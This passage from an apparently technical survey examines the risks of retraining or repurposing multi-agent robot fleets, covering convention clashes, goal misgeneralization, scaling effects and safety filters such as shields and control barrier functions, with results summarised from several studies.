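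The doorway game gives the same result. Robots retrained with other-play go left for any positive bonus, however small, and right for any negative one. By contrast, robots that already keep right continue to do so despite a bonus of almost 10 points if training continues from their old networks. Other-play might therefore make conventions more sensitive to small changes in the reward, because its choices depend on exactly which options are equal. Designers also have to update its list of symmetries when the reward changes. For example, if one color of card began to score double, shuffling the colors would no longer leave the game unchanged.

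The closest experiment to a change of reward is in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024). In its simplest game, two agents choose among three levers, but each sees its own inaccurate version of the levers' rewards. Agents trained with other-play for one level of inaccuracy coordinated well with partners at the same level. When the partner's information was worse, the pair did only as well as two agents who both had the worse information.

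Training agents on many levels of inaccuracy largely fixed this in games long enough for them to learn from each other's moves. But it helped little when only one of the two agents was trained this way and the other was trained the ordinary way. If the same holds for fleets, making the new robots more tolerant won't help much when they meet the old ones. The comparison is loose, because both agents in these games earn the same true reward, whereas the robots in a partly retrained fleet may have different goals.

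### Retraining part of a fleet

Right-of-way and yielding rules are conventions, even when an engineer would call them safety behavior. Retraining part of a fleet can therefore cause collisions, even if every robot in the fleet is competent.

If the company retrains 10 of its 40 robots and they come back keeping left, 300 of the 780 possible pairs, or 38 percent, will consist of one old and one new robot. If it retrains 20, the share rises to 51 percent. If it retrains only two, the share is just under 10 percent, but those two will almost always meet old robots, which make up 38 of their 39 possible partners. The problem would therefore show up almost at once in a small trial within the working fleet, but never in a trial held in a separate building with only new robots.

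After a collision between an old robot and a new one, an investigator could find nothing wrong with either. The new robot follows its reward and has never hit another robot with the same software, and the old one behaves exactly as it did when it passed its tests. The mistake was installing a policy in some robots without testing it against the rest. If two companies own the robots, neither may know that the other has released an update.

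Cross-play testing would catch this. Testers pair every software version in the building with itself and every other version, and record the collision rate for each pairing as well as the return. With two versions there are three pairings: old with old, new with new, and old with new. Ordinary tests before release cover only new with new. With five versions there are 15 pairings, 10 of them mixed.

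Cross-play shows that two versions disagree, but not what they disagree about. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures conventions in Hanabi more directly. For each card played, it calculates the chance that the card fails, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. If cards fail less often than this predicts, the players are probably relying on unstated meanings. Among experienced human players, cards failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted. For a series of AI agents trained to read progressively more into hints, the difference ranged from 1.6 to 21.7 points.

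A fleet owner could do something similar by comparing actual collisions at each crossing with the number expected if every robot treated the other's choice as a coin toss. Where the difference is large, safety may depend on convention, so those crossings would be the ones to check first after an update.

Fukushima and Puphal also found that testing one convention at a time can be misleading. Blocking a single convention lowered the score hardly more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, partly because the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each separately added up to 0.77. Similarly, an engineer who removes a fleet's yielding habits one at a time in simulation could find each dispensable and still see many collisions after an update that changes them all.

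Based on the doorway game, one easy precaution is to include frozen copies of the deployed robots among the training partners. With such a partner, A keeps right for any bonus below 11, even if it starts from a blank network. The company could also stop the whole fleet and update every robot before any of them moves, or set the choice of side by a fixed rule instead of having the policy learn it. But updating the robots would not change the conventions that people in the building follow, such as those of nurses who have spent a year stepping to one side for a robot.

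## New partners, larger fleets and new environments

A robot gets new partners when a company retrains part of the fleet or moves the robot to a hospital, where the fleet size and the building also change. Most experiments on such changes keep the objective fixed, so they cover only part of what a company needs to know before repurposing a fleet.

### An agent that followed the wrong partner

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated agent to learn by watching others. The agent moves through a hilly world with obstacles and has to visit several spheres in a particular order. It earns 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The order changes randomly between episodes, and nothing in the world reveals it. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right 1 time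 in 12.

The agent can find the order by trial and error, losing points along the way, or it can watch an expert bot that knows the order. It earns points only for its own visits, not for following the bot. To make the agent notice the bot, the experimenters also trained its network to predict the bot's position. The bot vanishes at random moments, so the agent has to remember the route.

In a small, empty world, the agent first learned to move around, then to follow the bot, and then to remember the route after the bot had gone. Eventually it learned to work out the order by experiment and no longer needed the bot. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that when the worlds became larger during training, the agent kept facing new difficulties, continued to benefit from the bot and never reached the independent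 stage.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the agent trained on varied worlds with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to another and lost points throughout. It scored far worse than it would have by standing still or moving at random, which usually earns 0 or 1 point. The agent receives its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

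The agent still steered around obstacles and kept up with its partner, so its skills were intact. By contrast, when the experimenters flipped its view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is an ordinary failure of skill. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the system still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior fits some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little more training or prompting would make it do the task well. The definition concerns only behavior, so it applies whether or not the network represents a goal internally.

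The agent's training was equally consistent with two goals, visiting the spheres in the right order and following its partner. Every partner in training knew the order, so following always earned reward. The reward rule was correct and stayed the same when the anti-expert arrived. The failure came from a cooperative habit that had made the agent a good teammate, and tests with the original partners would have shown only that the habit worked well.

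A delivery fleet could learn a similar habit. Suppose the warehouse robots learn to follow the robot ahead into a crossing, because the leader goes only when there is room for both. In the hospital, one of them follows another company's robot, which checks only that there is room for itself. The follower then stops in the path of a wheeled bed, even though its steering and braking work correctly.

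### Training against the unintended goal

An obvious remedy is to include unreliable partners in training. Shah and colleagues say the agent's designers suggested a wider range of partner bots for this, but neither group reports trying it. Shah and colleagues did test more varied training in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of each level. An agent trained on these normal levels ran to the end and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. An agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

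Small amounts of variety may not be enough, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" therefore call for the same behavior in most levels. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals differ. If the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner falls short of the best average return by at most α. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can stop anywhere within ε of the best return. It can then settle on the corner whenever

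α ≤ ε.

In two of the three games tested, agents trained on a random mixture of levels kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, about 1 percent was enough. A robot that encounters an unreliable partner in only one of every thousand training episodes might therefore learn very little from those encounters.

They tested an alternative that picks training levels by regret, the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training includes more of those levels. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

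Real training programs fell short of this, but they usually did better than random mixing. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when only 1 percent of levels distinguished between the goals. But in the most complex game, one of these methods did worse than random mixing because its estimate of the highest possible return was wrong. If no training level distinguished between the goals, the methods failed unless the program could create such levels.

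A robot company would need to build a simulator that can produce misleading partners, with a reward that is correct when they appear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used single agents in grid worlds, so it isn't yet known how well their approach works when the partner varies.

Retraining may not remove an unintended goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, and then retrained most of them to reach a different object. They tested 108 agents with 276 pairs of objects. Agents still valued features of the original object after retraining, even when the new object shared none of them. This study did change the objective, but only for single agents, and it did not measure harm. A fleet that has learned to follow its partners might also keep doing so after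 the company retrains it for hospital deliveries.

### From four agents to eight

A fleet can also grow by adding more agents of the kinds it already has. A fleet of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from four agents to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28. Each agent then has seven others to avoid instead of three.

In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) trained simulated robots in groups of four and tested them in groups of four, six and eight with no further training. Each robot observes only its own state, its goal and its nearest neighbor, but exchanges learned messages with the others. The robots learned by imitating CADRL, an expert policy that observes every robot. The table gives results in percent for groups of four and eight, and includes simpler imitators and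 a version of the new method without messages.

| Method | Success, 4 robots | Collisions, 4 robots | Success, 8 robots | Collisions, 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 97 | 3 | 92 | 6 |
| New method without messages | 31 | 69 | 52 | 47 |
| Simple imitation, no messages | 62 | 38 | 48 | 52 |
| Simple imitation with messages | 79 | 21 | 83 | 17 |
| CADRL, which sees every robot | 100 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

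The new method's collision rate doubled, while the number of other robots each robot had to avoid rose by a factor of 2.3. This suggests that the robots handled each encounter about as well as before but had more encounters. If the collision rate is the share of robots that collide, the expected number of colliding robots per run quadrupled, from 0.12 to 0.48, even though the risk to each robot only doubled.

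These figures are rough because they come from ten scenarios and four training runs. Two of the weaker methods also did better with eight robots than with four, which is hard to explain if the larger scenarios were simply more difficult.

Uncooperative partners raised the collision rate more than additional partners did. When two of the robots headed straight for their goals and ignored the others, the new method's collision rate was 19 percent with either four or eight robots. Adding four cooperative robots had raised it by only 3 percentage points. A hospital fleet could therefore collide more often than the larger warehouse fleet if some of the machines around it don't yield.

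The robots also depended heavily on their messages. In one example, four robots still reached their goals when communication was off for 75 percent of the time steps, because each could continue with its previous plan. When it was off for 95 percent, only one did. Elevators and shielded rooms could cause such interruptions. Koirala and Campbell taught the robots through demonstrations instead of a reward, so there are no reward weights to adjust, and a different objective would probably require new demonstrations.

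### One partner in many kitchens

Training agents in varied environments can prepare them for new partners as well as new environments. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* with agents that learned in self-play on layouts that changed from episode to episode.

They began with a game in which two agents earn points by standing on different target squares. On a fixed layout, self-play agents can settle on a habit such as "red goes up, blue goes down". If the squares and starting positions keep moving, that habit stops working even between the original partners. (Other-play discourages such habits by relabeling the game instead of changing the layout.)

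In a version with several correct ways to share the squares, agents trained on changing layouts scored 0.40 with new partners on the layout used to train the other agents. Agents from population training, which uses a varied set of partners on a single layout, scored 0.25, and agents from ordinary self-play scored 0.08. On new layouts, the agents trained on changing layouts scored 0.45 and the others scored almost zero.

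Jha and colleagues built a generator for the cooking game Overcooked that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. They trained agents in generated kitchens for 3 billion steps, then tested them with separately trained partners in the game's five standard kitchens, which were excluded from training. The agents coordinated better than agents that had trained in those five kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, two existing methods scored zero: Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of partners, and E3T, a leading method that adds randomness to the training partner's behavior.

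Specializing the agents with 100 million further steps in one kitchen reversed some of this. They worked better with new partners there but worse in unfamiliar kitchens. Tuning robots to one hospital's floor plan could similarly make them less suitable for the next hospital.

Combining the method with E3T, which added varied partners to the varied kitchens, lowered the average score in the five standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. The experimenters think the combination needs larger networks and longer training, so the drop may reflect limited compute more than a conflict between the two kinds of variety.

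Eighty people also played with the agents, forty in each of two standard kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens completed more orders with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, but fewer than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen. The cross-kitchen agents also collided with people least and received the best ratings as partners. Jha and colleagues noticed that these agents tended to get out of a person's way, sometimes completing fewer orders as a result.

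A collision in Overcooked wastes time but injures nobody, and the players controlled their characters through a web page. The reward and the rules of movement were also the same in every kitchen. Making way for others may have been useful in all of them because a blocked cook delivers less soup. That incentive could weaken if blocked moves reduced the reward less, but the experiment did not test this.

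### Racing drones against a person

The strongest evidence from physical machines comes from drone racing. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes 220-gram drones that were trained in simulation and then raced, with no further training, around a 75-meter indoor course at up to 22 meters per second.

The method, league self-play, gives the learning drone a wide range of opponents. In 75 percent of cases, these are earlier versions of itself. The rest come from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including reckless ones that fly as if they were alone. The simulator also models the downward air currents from nearby drones.

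In simulated races among one to eight copies of the same policy, the league-trained drones crashed in 23.3 percent of cases on average, compared with 78.0 percent for drones trained alone. These figures include crashes into gates and walls. The comparison favors the new method because drones trained alone can't observe their opponents. In races of four, the drones trained alone chose the same line and had an 85 percent chance of colliding at the first gate. Drones trained only against their own earlier versions are a stronger baseline. With four racers, they completed about 90 percent of the course, roughly the same as the league-trained drones.

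The league's advantage over that method appeared in larger groups, although its drones also got worse. They had trained in groups of four, and with eight racers they completed only 56 percent of the course on average. The success rate of Koirala and Campbell's robots fell by just 5 percentage points with the same doubling. The measures differ, but an owner can't apply one standard correction for a larger fleet.

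Testing drones only with the partners they trained with can be misleading. Four drones that learned together, each with its own network, avoided one another almost perfectly by taking complementary lines around the course. When copies of one of these drones raced each other, they completed only about 60 percent of the course.

Geles and colleagues also raced the league-trained drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who flew a drone of the same type. No human pilot had taken part in the training.

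| Race | Number of races | Course completed by learned drones | Course completed by the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learned drone against the pilot | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three learned drones against the pilot | 4 | 92% | 58% |

A learned drone and the pilot's drone touched once in the one-on-one races and never in the others. This is encouraging, but it covers only nine races with one pilot on one course. The pilot was usually behind and took more risks to catch up, so the learned drones probably rarely had to avoid him. A motion-capture system with 42 cameras also gave each drone the positions and speeds of all its competitors. A hospital robot has to locate people with its own sensors, and those people, unlike the pilot, aren't expecting to race.

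The researchers suggest that robots can learn to be safe through self-play without explicit safety constraints. Their drones had no separate limit on collisions, but the reward included penalties for colliding and for coming within 20 centimeters of another drone. When the researchers trained drones with a smaller penalty for closeness, which also reduced part of the collision penalty, the drones flew faster and completed less of the course. Training against a varied league of opponents did not remove the usual tradeoff between speed and risk.

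### Habits that work everywhere in training

Training in varied kitchens made agents better at working with new partners, but training in varied worlds didn't stop an agent from following the anti-expert. The difference may depend on which habits failed during training. "Red goes up" fails as soon as the layout changes, so agents trained on many layouts can't depend on it. Following an expert works in every world as long as the expert is right, and larger worlds gave the agent even more reason to do it. More varied training should therefore weaken habits that fail somewhere in the training range, but it may strengthen those that work throughout it.

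Training with a fixed reward doesn't prepare a robot for a change in the balance of that reward. Slowing down at blind corners, for example, can be the right choice in a million training buildings that share the same reward weights, but a robot trained only in those buildings doesn't learn what to do when time becomes twice as valuable. Gigaflow varied the reward weights during training, but the main tests with new partners, larger groups and new kitchens kept the objective fixed. Good results in a new domain are therefore not evidence that the same behavior will survive a new reward.

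Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features fixed, and that designers struggle to anticipate which ones will matter. They propose measuring how often a change in such a feature leads to goal misgeneralization. A fleet owner could start by listing what never varied in the simulator. Perhaps every partner was competent, every message arrived, the fleet never exceeded forty robots and the penalty for a late delivery was always the same. Changing these one at a time would reveal some of the dangerous behaviors. The owner would also have to change them together, because an unreliable partner, a lost message and a more urgent delivery could all occur at the same hospital crossing.

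## Safety filters that sit outside the learned policy

No test program can cover every mix of unreliable partners, lost messages and urgent deliveries, so a company may prefer not to depend on the policy for collision avoidance. It can put a separate component between the policy and the motors. At each step, this safety filter takes the current state x and the action u that the policy proposes, and outputs the action that the robots carry out:

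u_safe = F(x, u).

The filter F doesn't depend on the reward. It uses a model of how the robots move to predict the result of each proposed action, and replaces the action if that result would break a safety rule. It blocks a robot from entering an occupied crossing whether the shortcut would speed up delivery of a parcel or a blood sample. If F keeps the fleet safe for every possible sequence of proposed actions, it also does so for any policy that a new reward produces. This is a reason to certify the filter separately from the policy.

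A safety filter outside the learned policy still depends on the motion model, the sensors, the wording of the safety rule and, usually, the other robots having the same filter. Moving the robots to a hospital can change all of these.

### Shields computed from a written rule

A shield is a filter that engineers compute from a formal safety rule. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues adapted shields to teams in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, such as "two agents are never in the same cell". They also need a model of the environment, but it can be coarse. For two agents in a corridor, the model only needs to track the distance between them.

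A program combines the rule and the model into a game. One player controls the environment, the other chooses the agents' joint action, and the second player loses if the agents ever break the rule. The program then finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the agents can follow the rule forever, whatever the environment does. This region can exclude some collision-free states, such as one where two robots have not touched but are moving too fast to stop in time.

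In operation, the shield looks up the state that the proposed joint action leads to. If that state is in the winning region, the shield allows the action. If not, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible. For example, if one agent stays put and its neighbor tries to move into the same cell, the shield makes the neighbor stay where it is. During training, the neighbor also loses a point.

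A centralized shield covers the whole team and quickly becomes too large to compute as agents are added. With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and a hospital fleet of twelve has about 244 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralized shield for more than two agents on their maps, so they also built factored shields, each covering one block of the floor. An agent that crosses a border must leave one shield and join the next, and both shields must allow the move. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. Staying is safe because each shield keeps a departing agent's cell free until the agent has left.

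ElSayed-Aly and colleagues ran experiments on four grid maps with two agents each. They first tried to prevent collisions by increasing the penalty for them in the reward. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns as though it were alone, higher penalties didn't reliably remove collisions and made the agents take more steps. On two maps, the agents stopped pursuing their targets. CQ-learning, in which agents consider each other only where conflicts occur, responded better to the penalty but still had occasional collisions. The table shows averages from test episodes after training with CQ-learning.

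| Map | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, either shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, centralized shield | Steps, factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 0 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 0 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 0 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 0 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

On three of the four maps, the centralized shield also shortened the agents' routes, possibly because blocking unsafe actions made learning more stable. In two other tasks with four agents, unshielded teams collided about 207 and 14,419 times in 20,000 training episodes, while teams with factored shields never did. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded team earned more reward than the shielded team.

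The agents in these tests moved in small fixed steps and could always stay put, so the shield's model matched the simulator. The theory predicts zero collisions in that case. The tests provide little evidence about how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, a shield may have to allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that calculates the probability of an accident after each action, assuming the agent then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose probability is above a threshold, which is 5 percent over 15 steps in the sample code. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

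The protection from a shield like this still depends partly on the objective, because the threshold applies to each decision separately. An agent that takes ten independent 5 percent risks has about a 40 percent chance of at least one accident. A policy trained for speed may take the maximum permitted risk at every corner, while a cautious one may rarely do so. Changing the reward can therefore raise the accident rate even though the shield works exactly as before.

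### Checking that every robot can still stop

A filter can check only the state the team is about to enter, instead of analyzing every state in advance. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) does this with model-predictive shielding, which relies on a backup policy. For wheeled robots, the backup policy can be as simple as braking as hard as possible. At each step, the filter simulates the proposed actions for one step and then the backup policy until every robot has stopped. If no robot hits anything, the proposed actions go through. Otherwise, some or all of the robots switch to the backup policy.

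The safety proof starts from a state in which the robots can brake to a stop without a collision. Any combination of actions that passes the check leads to another such state. If no other combination passes, all the robots brake, which the previous check has shown to be safe. A team that starts at rest therefore never collides, whatever the learned policy proposes, as long as the simulation is correct.

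The simplest version treats the team as one large agent, so a single dangerous proposal makes every robot brake. MAMPS first brakes only the robots that would otherwise be in danger, then repeats the check because a braking robot may block another. In an example with three robots, the middle one brakes for an obstacle, the one to its right has to brake for the middle one, and the third keeps going. If the repeated checks don't find a safe combination, every robot brakes. With twelve robots, this takes at most 13 checks, compared with 4,096 if the filter tried every combination.

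Zhang and colleagues tested teams of three and four simulated robots among three or four obstacles. Without a shield, the learned policy was safe less than half the time in the most crowded setting, even though its reward included a collision penalty. With either version of the shield, no robot collided in any episode, but robots using MAMPS often reached their goals about ten times as frequently as those using the shield that treated the team as one agent. With MAMPS, teams of three did almost as well as without a shield, but teams of four did much worse, probably because the robots had to brake for one another more often.

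MAMPS needs a central computer, complete information about the robots and obstacles, and a model with no randomness. The backup policy also has to suit the new job. MAMPS treats a stopped robot as permanently safe, which is reasonable if everything else in the aisle has stopped too, but not if a porter is pushing a wheeled bed toward the robot and can't see past it.

### Making the smallest correction

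A control barrier function lets a filter adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it with a full stop. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the robots are safe and negative when they are not. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

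Suppose a robot that can change speed instantly has to stay at least 1 meter from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall in meters minus 1, and let α be 1 per second. The robot may approach the wall at a speed of at most αh. At 3 meters from the wall, h is 2, so the limit is 2 meters per second. At 1.5 meters, the limit is 0.5 meters per second.

Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal:

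minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

At a distance of 1.5 meters, the filter lowers a proposed speed of 1.5 meters per second to 0.5 but leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 unchanged. For a team, the filter minimizes the sum of the robots' squared corrections, subject to one condition for each robot. Each condition also involves the neighbors' actions, because those actions affect how quickly the gap closes.

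### A heavier load

Real robots need time to brake, so their barrier function has to include a braking rate. Suppose two robots drive toward each other in a straight aisle, each moving at 2 meters per second and able to brake at 2 meters per second squared. Each needs v²/2a = 1 meter to stop, so they must start braking while they are still at least 2 meters apart.

A barrier function for this case is

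h = √(4aD) − v_c,

where D is the gap, a is the maximum braking rate and v_c is the speed at which the gap closes. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, used an existing function of this form as a comparison for their own method. With v_c at 4 meters per second, h reaches zero at a gap of exactly 2 meters.

In their new job, the robots carry heavier loads. If the brakes supply a fixed force and the total mass doubles, the braking rate falls to 1 meter per second squared. Each robot now needs 2 meters to stop, so together they need a gap of 4 meters. But the filter still uses a = 2. At a gap of 3 meters, it calculates h as 0.9 and lets both robots continue at full speed. The true value is −0.5, which means braking can no longer prevent a collision. The filter applies full braking only when the gap reaches 2 meters, and the robots collide while each is still moving at 1.4 meters per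 second.

The failure in this example doesn't depend on the reward, so the filter would fail in the same way with the original warehouse policy. Its log would show nothing unusual until the braking starts. A lower speed limit would make the impact gentler but wouldn't fix the error, because the filter underestimates the stopping distance by half at every speed. MAMPS would make the same mistake if its simulation used the old braking rate.

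The company could set the braking rate for the heaviest load it allows, but then even lightly loaded robots would keep 4 meters apart, and the aisles would carry less traffic. It could instead weigh each load and update the filter, which would make the scale part of the safety system.

### Learned barriers for large teams

A good barrier function is difficult to write by hand for robots with complicated dynamics and many neighbors. GCBF+ therefore trains one neural network to calculate h for each agent from what that agent senses nearby, and a second network to choose actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single valid barrier of this kind can keep a team of any size free of collisions, provided the agents start in safe states and every action meets the barrier condition. Because neighbors come and go, the theorem requires a neighbor's influence on h to fade to zero at the edge of the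 sensing range.

The theorem doesn't show that the trained network is a valid barrier, and the paper calls verifying this difficult, if not impossible. The evidence for the network comes from tests. After training with eight agents, more than 80 percent of agents avoided collisions in teams of over 1,000, so up to about 200 agents in a team of 1,024 could still have collided. With simpler dynamics, over 98 percent of agents reached their goals safely among 128 obstacles.

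The same paper also describes tests with small drones. Six drones exchanged positions in 32 trials without colliding. In another test with a different goal-seeking controller, four drones landed safely on moving ground robots. This result is encouraging for reuse on new tasks, but the demonstration was small.

GCBF+ computes the smallest correction for the whole team only during training, because doing so takes a central computer. The second network learns to imitate the result. In operation, nothing checks whether an action meets the barrier condition, so GCBF+ isn't strictly a filter once it is running. If the owner installs a new goal-seeking controller, the network may have to correct proposed actions unlike those it trained on. The drone and office-agent experiments showed that safe behavior can generalize worse than task skill.

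The same group later moved further from a separate filter in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), which trains a policy and a barrier together without a model of the dynamics. The barrier's value in each state is the worst safety violation, or the nearest approach to one, that the current policy would reach from there. They prove that this quantity meets the barrier condition for any policy, and they report safety rates near 100 percent in simulation. But the barrier describes what one policy would do, and no filter corrects the robots' actions in operation. If the company retrains the policy for a new reward, safety again depends on how well that training goes.

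*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in the braking example more directly. Its network takes as input how much each robot can change its velocity in every direction within a short time, given its current speed and limits. In principle, weaker brakes would change this input and the network could respond, but the company would still have to supply the correct limits.

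The system was trained with eight robots of four types and tested with up to 128. In the largest team, 98.9 percent of robots kept their required distance throughout a run. Changing the maximum steering angle of the car-like robots from 40 degrees to 30 or 50 changed safety by at most 1.5 percentage points. Other versions were trained without car-like robots, then tested with car-like robots added to the team. In teams of 128, the car-like robots were about 42 percentage points safer with the new method than with methods that only label each robot's type. But across all tests with this unfamiliar type, average safety was 86.1 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for familiar types.

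A safety rate of 98.9 percent can still mean frequent violations across a fleet. A run lasts up to 90 seconds, so if 1.1 percent of robots break the distance rule in that time, there are about 440 violations per thousand robot-hours, compared with the example limit of one collision over the same period. The comparison is rough because the simulation was crowded and the required distance includes a margin, so not every violation is a collision. Kim and colleagues also proved a safety theorem, but it assumes that the barrier is valid and that every action meets the barrier's condition. They leave guarantees for the learned policy, which updates its commands at intervals instead of continuously, to future work.

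### A learned avoidance module on new tasks

A company could also train a separate network to avoid hazards and keep it when the task changes. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, tested this with a single simulated agent. The "instinct" network sees the situation and the action a_P that the main policy proposes. It outputs its own action a_I and a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out the mixture

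m·a_P + (1 − m)·a_I.

When m is 1, the main policy is in full control. When m is 0, the instinct network is.

Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach a target with no hazards. They then froze it, added hazard zones and trained the instinct network. They rewarded the network more when it left the policy alone and the agent made progress, and penalized it heavily for letting the agent enter a hazard. Finally, they froze the instinct network and combined it with new, untrained policies on two other tasks, pressing the correct one of four buttons and pushing a box to a target.

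The agents with the instinct network entered hazards far less often while learning than agents without it, even those that had already practiced avoiding hazards on the first task. They earned slightly less reward on the button task and about the same on the box task. On the button task, they still committed a median of 608 violations over a training run of about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes.

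This experiment is unusually close to the owner's problem because the objective changed and the researchers counted violations. It supports the idea that avoidance can carry over when a separate network handles it. But the agent's body and the appearance of the hazards stayed the same in every task. The agent also had a separate set of sensor readings just for hazards, whereas a hospital robot has no sensor channel that marks everything dangerous. The instinct network learned from a reward that included progress on the first task, so its balance between caution and speed comes partly from the old objective.

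### Deadlock and conflicting corrections

Two robots that meet in a doorway can stop safely and then stay there indefinitely, because each policy keeps outputting a command to move forward and each filter keeps blocking it. One cause of this deadlock is that the filter computes the smallest correction for the current moment, but a robot might need to back up for several seconds to let the other through.

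In the GCBF+ tests, fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded, and Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlock was the cause. With a competing method that used reinforcement learning and a collision penalty, almost all agents arrived but many more collided. GCBF+ has since become a component in other systems, where deadlock remains a problem. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses it to carry out plans for new tasks, but leaves obstacles out of its tests with large teams because of known deadlocks.

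*Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of congestion on robots with and without a safety filter. The filter predicts where a robot will be after a short time and checks whether a safety circle around that point fits inside the free space that the robot's laser scanner detects. If the circle doesn't fit, the filter tries similar speeds and other turning rates. Without the filter, 31 to 45 percent of runs ended in a collision, depending on how close the robots had to get to their targets, compared with none when the filter was used.

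They then increased the number of robots, with 100 runs for each team size.

| Robots | Runs with a collision | Successful runs | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| 7 | 0% | 78% | 22% |
| 8 | 0% | 68% | 32% |

Robots that arrived first blocked the space around the targets, and the filter kept the others from pushing through. None of the 100 runs had a collision, but that is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent.

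Deadlock matters for retargeting because learned conventions often prevent it. If the company retrains some of its robots and they start keeping left, a filter can turn head-on collisions with the older robots into standoffs. A standoff is much better than a collision, but a blocked corridor can still delay a patient on the way to surgery. If a third of deliveries time out, the owner also has a reason to loosen the filter.

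Corrections can also contradict each other. A robot between two others may have to brake to avoid the one in front and speed up to avoid the one behind. No action satisfies both conditions, so designers need a rule for this case. *GCBF+* used for comparison one handmade barrier that makes robots brake as hard as they can whenever the conditions conflict. Nearly all of those robots stayed safe, but few reached their goals.

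### Machines and hazards the filter doesn't cover

Many filters for teams divide the work of avoiding a collision among the robots. In one common design, each robot's filter makes half of the required correction and relies on the other robot for the rest. In the braking example with light loads, a gap of 2 meters is enough only because both robots brake. If the other robot has no filter and continues at 2 meters per second, the two collide after about 0.6 seconds, while the first robot is still braking. GCBF+ also depends on its neighbors, since its agents trained with partners that all used the same policy. Its drones did avoid an obstacle that a person moved at random, but that obstacle was no larger or faster than a drone.

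Pranger and Könighofer's tool can treat agents outside the protected group as adversaries that try to cause an accident. The resulting guarantee holds whatever those agents do, but a robot that must allow for anything a passing visitor might do may hardly be able to move. A hospital would probably need a less pessimistic model, such as one that assumes a top speed for people and beds. That assumption would need to be checked on the wards.

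A filter also can't prevent a harm that its rule doesn't cover. When engineers build a shield, they remove every feature that the rule doesn't mention, to keep the computation manageable. If the warehouse rule covers robots, shelves and people on foot, a drip line trailing across a hospital floor won't be in the shield's model. A laser scanner that measures at a single height can also miss the overhanging frame of a bed.

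Some of these harms involve no collision. Suppose that under the new objective, the quickest way to collect urgent samples is to wait beside the elevator, in front of a fire door. The filter allows this because the waiting robot is a safe distance from everything. In the warehouse, the robots had no reason to wait in front of a fire door, so nobody wrote a rule against it.

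## Deference to human stop and override commands

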